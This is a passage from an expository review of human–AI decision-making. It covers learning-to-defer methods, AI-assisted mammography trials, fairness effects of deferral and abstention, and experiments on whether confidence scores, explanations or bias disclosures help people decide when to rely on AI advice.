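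Another experiment simulated a person using answers that crowd workers had given for such pictures. This simulated person was right 95.2% of the time alone and 96.3% of the time when combined with the jointly trained system. With separate models, the combination reached only 95.1%, no better than the person alone. But the jointly trained system passed 48% of the pictures to the person, compared with 21% for the separate models. The extra handovers produced 1.2 more right answers per 100 pictures, so they are worthwhile only if asking the person once is less of a burden than about 0.04 errors.

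Both approaches need records that contain the case, the correct answer and the person's decision. Few organisations have all three for every case. In the crowd-worker experiment, only 5,000 pictures had human answers for training, so another model predicted which of the other 50,000 a person would have got wrong. Missing correct answers are harder to replace. The lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The records may also be misleading if a doctor who used to read every X-ray now gets only the difficult ones and becomes more careful or more tired as a result.

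Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on records of criminal defendants and patients, with simulated decision-makers. They made some of these decision-makers less accurate overall than the model by flipping 30% of their decisions about one subgroup. The best combination of model and decision-maker still beat either alone, because the model learned to pass on more cases from the subgroup where the decision-maker was reliable. This is encouraging, but the simulated judges knew whether each defendant would go on to commit a violent offence, which no real judge could know and which is part of what the model had to predict.

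### Choosing among several experts

If several people are available, the system can subtract the cost of asking each one from that person's accuracy and pick the highest result:

| Who decides | Accuracy on such cases | Cost of asking | Accuracy minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 80% | 0 | 0.80 |
| General radiologist | 85% | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Paediatric radiologist | 95% | 0.10 | 0.85 |

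Here the paediatric radiologist should get the case. The penalty for asking an expert can also reflect the expert's limited time. If the paediatric radiologist is busy and the penalty for asking them rises to 0.15, the case should go to the general radiologist. If 50 cases a day qualify for a specialist who can read 20, the hospital can raise the penalty until only the 20 cases that would benefit most from the specialist remain.

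Learning these accuracies is harder than using them. The usual methods need every doctor to read every training case, so five doctors and 10,000 cases require 50,000 readings. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes asking only some of the experts about each case. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses data where a few experts are the best choice for most cases, so a model may rarely learn to pick a specialist. A hospital that treats mostly adults would have this problem with its paediatric radiologist.

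Adding experts can make the model worse at its own task. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, trace this to the difficulty of learning which expert to trust, a problem that doesn't arise with only one expert. During training, their method picks an expert who is confident and correct, which makes the problem much like deferring to a single person.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) presents a way to defer cases without training a deferral model. The system uses conformal prediction, described earlier, to list the answers that remain plausible. If the list contains only pneumonia and bronchitis, the system looks for the doctor who is best at telling those two apart, regardless of their record on heart failure. It measures this skill by each doctor's accuracy on past cases where both the doctor's answer and the right answer were on the list.

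That measure can rank a less accurate doctor higher, because it ignores cases where the doctor's answer was not on the list. Suppose two doctors have each seen 100 patients with pneumonia or bronchitis. One got 80 right and confused the two diseases in the other 20, for a score of 80%. The other got 60 right, confused the diseases in 10 and diagnosed heart failure in 30. Those 30 errors don't count, so this doctor scores 60/70, or 86%, and gets the next patient.

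Accuracy can also change while the system is in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts whose availability and reliability vary. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers experts with limited time, whose accuracy the system learns from feedback that arrives late and only for some cases. A system that learns this way has to keep sending some cases to every expert. Otherwise, an expert who made a few early mistakes would get no more cases, and the system could not correct its low estimate of that expert's accuracy.

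Of the existing techniques, learning to defer comes closest to letting a system identify which expertise it lacks. The system can learn that a paediatric radiologist reads small children's X-rays better than it does, provided that its records include enough small children. If the records covered only adults, it would have had no evidence about who should read the four-month-old girl's X-ray. It doesn't learn what the radiologist knows, and it can't request a kind of expert who isn't on its list. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* mentions work on adapting to experts who were not in the training data, which would help when a new doctor joins but not when the hospital has no suitable specialist.

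### Deferral in medical screening

Breast screening is a natural place to try deferral. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that in Germany two radiologists independently read each mammogram, although most show no sign of cancer and radiologists are in short supply.

CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, learns when to rely on an existing diagnostic AI system and when to defer to doctors. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC needs the AI system's confidence score, the doctor's reading and the true diagnosis for each past case. It doesn't need the image or access to the AI system's inner workings, so a hospital could use it with commercial software it can't modify.

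CoDoC estimates how often the AI system and the doctors were each right about past patients with each score. It defers to the doctors at scores where they did better, typically in the middle of the range. Few women in screening have cancer, so the raw estimates are noisy, and CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, tested it on past mammograms of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer:

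| Who decides | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

In both CoDoC rows, deferred cases went to the usual two readers. The setting that reduced false alarms would have prevented about 200 recalls of healthy women, or roughly a fifth of the false alarms, though the researchers' headline figure is 25%. It would also have cut the doctors' workload by about two-thirds.

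These results come from historical records, and no clinic used CoDoC to make decisions. The English version learned from 12,169 examples, only 243 of which showed cancer, though Dvijotham and Cemgil say a few hundred training examples are typically enough. CoDoC also doesn't help every AI system. In tests on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three commercial products. For two others, no deferral rule based on their scores could have made a significant improvement.

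A rule that uses only the score can't separate patients with similar scores, such as the healthy infant and the boy with pneumonia. CoDoC would probably have deferred both or neither.

Newer trials have tested simpler rules on real patients. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine*. The AI system cleared low-risk mammograms without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. For comparison, radiologists also read all the mammograms in the standard way. Among 31,301 women, the AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to cancer.fr. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the strategy also found more cancers. Because the radiologists had AI support on the mammograms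 they read, the extra cancers aren't evidence that skipping the human reading of low-risk mammograms improves detection.

This strategy uses a risk threshold and does not estimate how well a particular radiologist would do. That may be enough for screening, since a doctor can add little to a scan that is almost certainly normal. It would work less well for difficult diagnoses, where doctors' skills differ more.

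ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, in which an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, so a person was involved in every case. The researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected with AI support. Fewer aggressive and advanced cancers also appeared between screening rounds, which is reassuring because cancers that screening misses often come to light then.

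In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI in breast screening that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it won't solve the immediate shortage of radiologists. Deferral can reduce how many cases people have to read, but someone must still be free to read the deferred ones.

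### Passing on cases to make decisions fairer

A system can also pass cases to a person to reduce bias, which here means unequal error rates or unequal predictive accuracy between groups. A 2019 article in The Conversation proposes that an algorithm should find the cases where its own decision would create bias and hand them to a person. According to the article, the algorithm could then be "completely unbiased" about the people it does decide on, but this "concentrates" the potential for bias in a smaller set of decisions rather than eliminating it.

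*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) presents the method, which avoids the conflict described earlier between equal error rates and equally accurate predictions by choosing which cases a lender's model keeps. If the scores are calibrated within each group, and the kept cases have the same mix of scores in both groups, the same share of kept applicants will repay in each group. Any single approval threshold will then give both groups the same error rates, the same share of approved applicants who repay and the same share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

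Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score of either 80% or 20%, and approves those with 80%. Each group has 100 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 80% | 60 | 40 |
| Applicants with a score of 20% | 40 | 60 |
| Passed to a loan officer | 20 with a score of 80% | 20 with a score of 20% |
| Good payers approved, among kept cases | 32 of 40 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
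| Bad payers approved, among kept cases | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Good payers approved overall, if the officer follows the scores | 48 of 56 (86%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| Bad payers approved overall, if the officer follows the scores | 12 of 44 (27%) | 8 of 56 (14%) |

The system treats the groups equally in the cases it keeps. But if the loan officer approves the 20 people from group A and refuses the 20 from group B, following their scores, the final decisions are the same as if the system had never deferred. The officer can improve on this only by knowing something the score leaves out. Canetti and colleagues note that even then, these four measures still conflict for the process as a whole.

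The system passes people to the loan officer because their group has too many people with their score. Its predictions for them are as certain as for everyone else, so they aren't difficult cases either. When Canetti and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, the software that predicts reoffending, it passed on mainly defendants with very high or very low scores. The Conversation article's description of the cases left to people as "fuzzy, difficult decisions" therefore fits the method poorly.

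Equalising all four measures also required the system to defer many cases. In data on 5,278 Black and white defendants, it had to defer about 36% of all cases if it deferred only Black defendants, and about 25% if it deferred only white defendants or equal shares of both groups. Deferring only white defendants meant deferring about two-thirds of them. Another version used two thresholds for each group and deferred the uncertain cases in between. It deferred fewer than 20% of cases, but it equalised only predictive accuracy and applied a much stricter standard to Black defendants.

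Deferring a decision can harm the person waiting for it. Canetti and colleagues point out that a defendant may stay in jail while waiting for another hearing, and that a delayed loan may hurt poorer applicants most. A lender that equalises error rates across groups by deferring cases should also compare how long each group waits.

### Confident errors that stay with the system

Passing a case to a person whenever the model's confidence falls below a set threshold can widen accuracy gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five image and text datasets. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or fell. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised that group's accuracy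 from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 points. On a test of hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing group fell as the model abstained more.

This happens when a model relies on a misleading clue. One test was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often drain the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then confidently misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

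Suppose these patients make up 100 of 1,000 people, and a model has the following results:

| | Patients with fluid but no tube | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 10 | 630 |
| Right but unsure | 25 | 135 |
| Wrong but unsure | 15 | 108 |
| Wrong and confident | 50 | 27 |
| Accuracy if the model answers every case | 35% | 85% |
| Accuracy if it abstains when unsure | 17% | 96% |

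With abstention, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89%, but 50 of the 100 patients who most need a doctor's attention never reach one, because the model is confident and wrong about them. A hospital that checks only overall accuracy would miss this problem and conclude that abstention works well.

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a common class of symmetric distributions of confidence, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. A group whose accuracy rises may still fall further behind other groups. In their tests, the lowest-scoring groups did worse than they would have if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been spread across groups at random.

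Their remedy is to make accuracy more equal before the model starts to abstain, using a training method that minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. Abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets, although small gaps remained on two. The method works only if the training data record each person's group.

This finding also limits the method proposed by Canetti and colleagues, which assumes that a score means the same thing in every group. That assumption fails if the system is confidently wrong about one group much more often than about others. A lender or hospital should therefore check calibration by group before it defers cases for the sake of fairness.

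### When the person is biased too

The person who receives a case may also treat groups unequally. Madras and colleagues argue that a system should then defer less often for the group that the person treats badly. They add a penalty to the training loss for differences in error rates between groups, calculated from the final decisions of the system and the person together. With a heavily biased simulated decision-maker, the model learned to defer at different rates for different groups. At a given level of fairness, the combined decisions were more accurate than when the model ignored who would receive the case.

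Sending fewer cases from one group to a person who is biased against it requires good evidence of that bias. It may also hide the problem, since a biased judge is still biased in the cases from that group that he or she does get. A court with enough data to train a model to route cases this way could also use the data to show the judge the pattern.

Deferring to a fair person can still make decisions less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on 24,783 tweets, which a model classified as hate speech, offensive or neither. They measured bias as the difference between how often harmless tweets in African-American English and other harmless tweets were flagged. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the system deferred by comparing the model's confidence with the expert's, the gap in the final decisions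 was 0.449, about twice the model's own. This is probably because the model kept its confident errors about African-American English tweets, while the expert corrected false alarms mostly on the others.

The combined gap was only 0.151 with an expert who made more errors on the other tweets and whose own gap was 0.084. A platform therefore can't predict how fair the final decisions will be by testing the model and the moderators separately. It has to compare error rates across all the final decisions, including those people made.

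## Do people decide better when the system reports its limits?

Often an AI system advises on every case and a person decides whether to follow the advice. Information about the system's limits should help that person, but only if it shows which answers are likely to be wrong and the person can find better ones. In many experiments, at least one of these conditions was not met.

### When to follow the advice

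Li and Steyvers calculate how much a person could gain from a confidence score by using it perfectly. Suppose the person is equally likely to be right on every case. The system is right more often when its confidence is high, so at some confidence level, which they call the switch-point, it is right exactly as often as the person. Below the switch-point, the person should keep their own answer, and above it they should take the system's. If the system is well calibrated, the switch-point for someone who is right 55% of the time is 55%. If the system is overconfident, the person has to learn that the switch-point is higher, perhaps 80%.

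The model uses the two bell curves described earlier, for the system's confidence in its right and wrong answers, with centres d standard deviations apart. If θ is the system's accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right is

joint accuracy = c × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)],

where

r = (logit(c) − logit(θ)) / d − d / 2,

logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

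The number r is the switch-point's position, in standard deviations from the centre of the curve for right answers. Φ(r) is the share of the system's right answers that the person mistakenly rejects because they fall below the switch-point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that the person correctly rejects. The expression in square brackets is the share of cases that the person decides alone, and multiplying it by c gives the share that they decide alone and get right. The last term is the share of cases in which the person accepts a right answer from the system.

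If a person is right 55% of the time and a system is right 66% of the time with an AUC of 0.76, then d is about 1 and r is −0.96. The person should therefore reject 17% of the system's right answers and 51% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 cases, the person then decides about 29 alone and gets 16 of them right. They also accept 55 right answers from the system, for a total of 71, compared with 66 if they followed the system every time.

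Li and Steyvers describe their framework as an upper bound because it assumes the person knows exactly what each score is worth. At the other extreme, someone who is only guessing, like the unskilled doctor in the earlier example, gains nothing from a more sensitive score.

### A test with coloured dots

To test the model, Li and Steyvers showed 110 people three-second animations of dots in four colours. There were 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, and participants had to pick the most common colour. They gave an answer, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. After each of the 100 trials, they learned the right answer.

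Each participant worked with one of five assistants, whose accuracy and sensitivity the researchers had set. Before seeing the advice, participants were right 55% of the time on average:

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUC | Predicted joint accuracy | Observed joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
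| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The predictions come from entering 55% for the person and each assistant's accuracy and AUC into the formula above, not from Li and Steyvers.

Every group came within four percentage points of the prediction. Two groups slightly exceeded it, which is possible because the formula treats everyone as equally skilled and equally sure on every trial. For example, the people who worked with the last assistant were right 57% of the time before seeing its advice, and using 57% in the formula instead of 55% raises the prediction to 78%.

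The assistant that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four that were right 66% of the time. It gave 45 wrong answers in 100 trials, but its confidence was low on nearly all of them. A person could accept the 55 right answers and get about 25 of the other 45 right alone, for a total of about 80. The assistant with an AUC of 0.50 gave only 34 wrong answers, but its confidence didn't distinguish them from the right ones, so its users could do little better than accept every answer. When two assistants are equally sensitive, accuracy should still matter. The formula gives the more accurate one a five-point advantage, but people reached 78% with both.

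The experiment was unusually favourable to confidence scores because participants saw the right answer after every trial, so they could learn how well the assistant's confidence matched its accuracy. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The formula also assumes that people are as accurate on cases where the system is unsure as on other cases. But a blurred or unusual X-ray may be hard for both the person and the system. If people correctly answered only 30% of the 45 cases the less accurate assistant got wrong, their total correct would fall from about 80 to 69, which is hardly better than accepting every answer from an assistant that is right 66% of the time.

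An AUC of 0.99 is also far above what real systems achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results for language models on realistic factual questions and finds values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. For a person who is right 55% of the time and a system that is right 66% of the time, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 69% to 74% across that range. A perfectly rational user would therefore gain three to eight percentage points over always following the system, and a real user would probably gain less.

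### Reporting what the confidence is worth

Without feedback, people need another way to learn how far to rely on a confidence score. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, propose that the system supply this information. They list four things a system could report: its decision or long-run accuracy, its confidence in a particular decision, its long-run sensitivity, and an account of how it reached its decision and its confidence. They argue that most studies have left out long-run sensitivity.

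The argument draws on experiments with pairs of people. In one, two people looked at faint striped patterns and judged which of two displays contained the odd one out. Partners of similar skill did better together by sharing how confident they were. When one partner was much better, the pair's combined judgements were worse than that partner's own. A later study found that pairs gained more from working together when their confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

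Lee and colleagues outline a way to test their proposal with AI systems but do not report having done so. The form of the report could matter a great deal, since few doctors would know how to use an AUC of 0.76. Lee and colleagues suggest that users may find the M-ratio easier to interpret because its ideal value is 1. But a high M-ratio could mislead users, because a model with an M-ratio of 1 can still have a low AUC, as in the earlier example. A record of how often the system was right at each level of confidence would be more useful to the doctor, who could read the switch-point from it.

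Lee and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations or confidence ratings changed how much people trusted a system without making their decisions more accurate. Asking users in a survey whether they found a confidence score helpful therefore can't establish that it improved their decisions.

### What people infer from an explanation

Most language models answer without a confidence score, so users have to judge from the text how reliable the answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

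The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and they gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, even though the extra length did not help them pick out errors.

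The researchers then had the models begin each explanation by saying they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants' estimates rose and fell with these words. The researchers then kept only the cases where the words matched the model's real confidence, to see what effect accurate wording would have. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers selected these cases from existing responses, nobody in the experiment used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

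Participants who worked on multiple-choice questions also had to choose an answer themselves, and the matching words did not improve their answers. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model. Across both models used for these questions, participants who departed from the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Since 39% is well below the model's usual accuracy, participants had found some of its weaker answers.

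The switch-point model suggests that the participants had little to gain anyway. Steyvers and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people without specialist knowledge get about 35% of similar questions right. For such a person working with a system that has GPT-3.5's accuracy and sensitivity, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 55%, only three percentage points above the system alone. The participants understood the warnings but did not know enough to use them. A doctor who can't read an infant's chest X-ray would be in the same position if the software warned that its score was doubtful.

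### When an answer is always available

People can also respond to uncertainty by declining to answer, but a system that always gives an answer seems to discourage this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. All participants could decline to answer. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong, and the others had no AI.

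| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 2: the same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 3: the same, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
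| 4: the same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Some participants must have accepted the AI's wrong answers in place of right ones they already had or could have worked out. People with AI were also much more confident. In the second experiment, their confidence averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI.

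In the versions with money at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. These stakes made people request the AI's advice a little less often and answer more accurately when they had access to it. In the third experiment, where every question carried a reminder of the payments, people with AI still answered 76% of the questions wrongly and 16% correctly. At those rates, a participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents without AI and nothing if they declined every question.

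These results come from an extreme case, in which the researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Following a reliable system is usually sensible, so it would have been hard to distinguish from overreliance. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 were often right on all but the hardest question. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right. The experiments also did not vary whether the AI expressed doubt. They show how people behave when a system answers regardless of what it knows, but they don't show whether an "I don't know" from the system would make people more willing to admit that they don't know either.

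### Probabilities or explanations

A system can report its doubts with a number or in words, and the better choice seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats in studies of university students in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In one study, the students solved visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. In another, they answered verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers picked ten questions for each study so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

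They counted how often students accepted right advice, and how often they recovered from wrong advice, which meant rejecting it and also finding the right answer:

| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
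| LSAT questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT questions | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students shown probabilities recovered from about 30 of 80 errors, compared with about 13 of 80 for students shown explanations. The evidence for this difference is weak. Each group had only 20 students, who faced four errors each, and a test across all the types of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The answers also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the group with explanations and a specialised image model called DCNet for the group with probabilities, so students may have found one model's mistakes easier to spot. Students shown probabilities also rejected more correct advice, so their overall accuracy was only 3.5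 points higher.

The order reversed on the LSAT questions, where explanations did much better than probabilities and the differences were significant. One likely reason is that the language model, ChatGPT-5, often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities were of little use for finding errors. But readers can check the steps in an explanation of a verbal argument against the question. Students who saw explanations accepted more of the right answers and also corrected more of the wrong ones, so they were not simply trusting the AI more. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

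Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In a third study, 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When an explanation was added, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but they became more confident in their answers. Specialists may not benefit much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

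Cohen and colleagues also tested a mechanical rule on the responses of students who had seen probabilities for the visual puzzles. The rule used the AI's answer when its most likely option was far enough ahead of the next one, and the student's answer otherwise. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, nine percentage points more than the students. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the same responses, so the gain might be smaller in a new group. Still, it suggests that the students did not fully use the information in the probabilities they saw.

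### Disclosing a bias

A confidence score applies to one answer, but a bias, here meaning a systematic error linked to a patient characteristic such as age, affects many. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice such a bias when an explanation of the AI's output reveals it. In a randomised trial, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

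Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For the age-biased model, the heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density.

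| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. The biased models lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. Heatmaps reduced that loss by 2.3 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the result is consistent with no benefit or a moderate one.

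The trial is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to expose bias, but weaker evidence about disclosure in general, because nobody told the clinicians in words what was wrong. To learn this from a heatmap, they had to notice that the highlighted areas were bones, realise that bones show a patient's age, and conclude that age was driving the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues did not test a written warning that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, which would have made all three steps unnecessary.

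A warning of that kind would still have to include numbers. Suppose when a model is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time for younger patients but only 60% for older ones. A doctor who is right 73% of the time should follow the model for younger patients but not for older ones. If the warning is only that the model is "less accurate for older patients", the doctor can't tell whether it is right 78% of the time for them, and so still worth following, or 60%. The developers could supply the figure by checking calibration separately for each group.

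Some measures of bias can't guide individual decisions. If a lender's model approves one group ten percentage points more often than another, a loan officer who learns this still can't tell which applicants the model wrongly refused. The figure is more useful to people who can change the model or review its decisions as a whole.

### Doing better together than either alone

Most of these experiments compare one way of presenting advice with another. A harder test is whether the person and the system together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. Li and Steyvers found that complementarity depended on the assistant's sensitivity. In their experiment, raising the assistant's AUC from 0.50 to 0.99 increased assisted people's margin over the better of the person or the system alone by about ten percentage points.

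In the wider literature, complementarity is the exception. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which did not use generative AI. The same researchers have since built an automated analysis of experiments with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report its results as of October 2026. Both analyses measure differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

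| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Person and AI together, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person and AI together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI advice usually improves people's decisions, but on average people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. Two analyses with almost no studies in common both reached this result.

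In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both in identifying birds and in spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less often than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

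The switch-point model suggests another reason. As systems become more accurate than their users, users have less to gain from overriding them and more to lose, unless the systems' confidence becomes much more sensitive or the users have information that the systems lack. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time with an AUC of 0.80, and its user is right 70% of the time. A perfectly rational user would override the system in about 1.5% of cases and raise joint accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. A user who overrode it in a random 10% of cases would lower joint accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

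The 2024 analysis also found that showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the results. This seems to contradict the experiment with the coloured dots, but the analysis recorded only whether people saw the AI's confidence, not how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A system that gave every answer 80% confidence would have counted the same as one with an AUC of 0.99. The finding is good evidence that adding a confidence score to the screen is not enough, but we can learn little from it about highly sensitive scores.

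Another possible reason is that participants seldom had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were given the right answers during the task. Explanations were associated with a gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone when participants had this feedback (+0.30), and with a loss when they didn't (−0.31). People can use feedback to find out which explanations to trust, and without it they may trust an explanation just because it is persuasive.

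The estimated gain is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and comes from only 24 comparisons. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that randomize it. If feedback does cause the gain, a hospital could make its system's confidence scores more useful by regularly showing doctors the outcomes of past cases.

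The 2026 analysis differs on explanations. It found that people using generative AI improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, whether measured against the person alone or against whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory, because the experiments that used explanations or divided the work may also have differed from the others in their tasks and participants.

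Only 171 of the 1,955 results in that analysis compare the combination with the better of the person alone and the AI alone, since most experiments never measured the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the current ones. With better models, the combination would have to meet a higher standard, and people would need knowledge that the model lacks or confidence that better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

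## How should self-monitoring and human oversight be combined?

A confidence score that picks out wrong answers would help people oversee AI systems, but researchers disagree about how far to trust a score from the system itself. Some argue that people can't check everything, so systems have to flag their own weak points. Others argue against relying on a system's account of itself, because whatever made an answer wrong can make the account wrong too.

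### The case for self-reports

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which people with expertise in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better when they used what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, or concentrated on borderline grades. Both approaches need some idea of where errors are likely, which the AI's self-report could supply.

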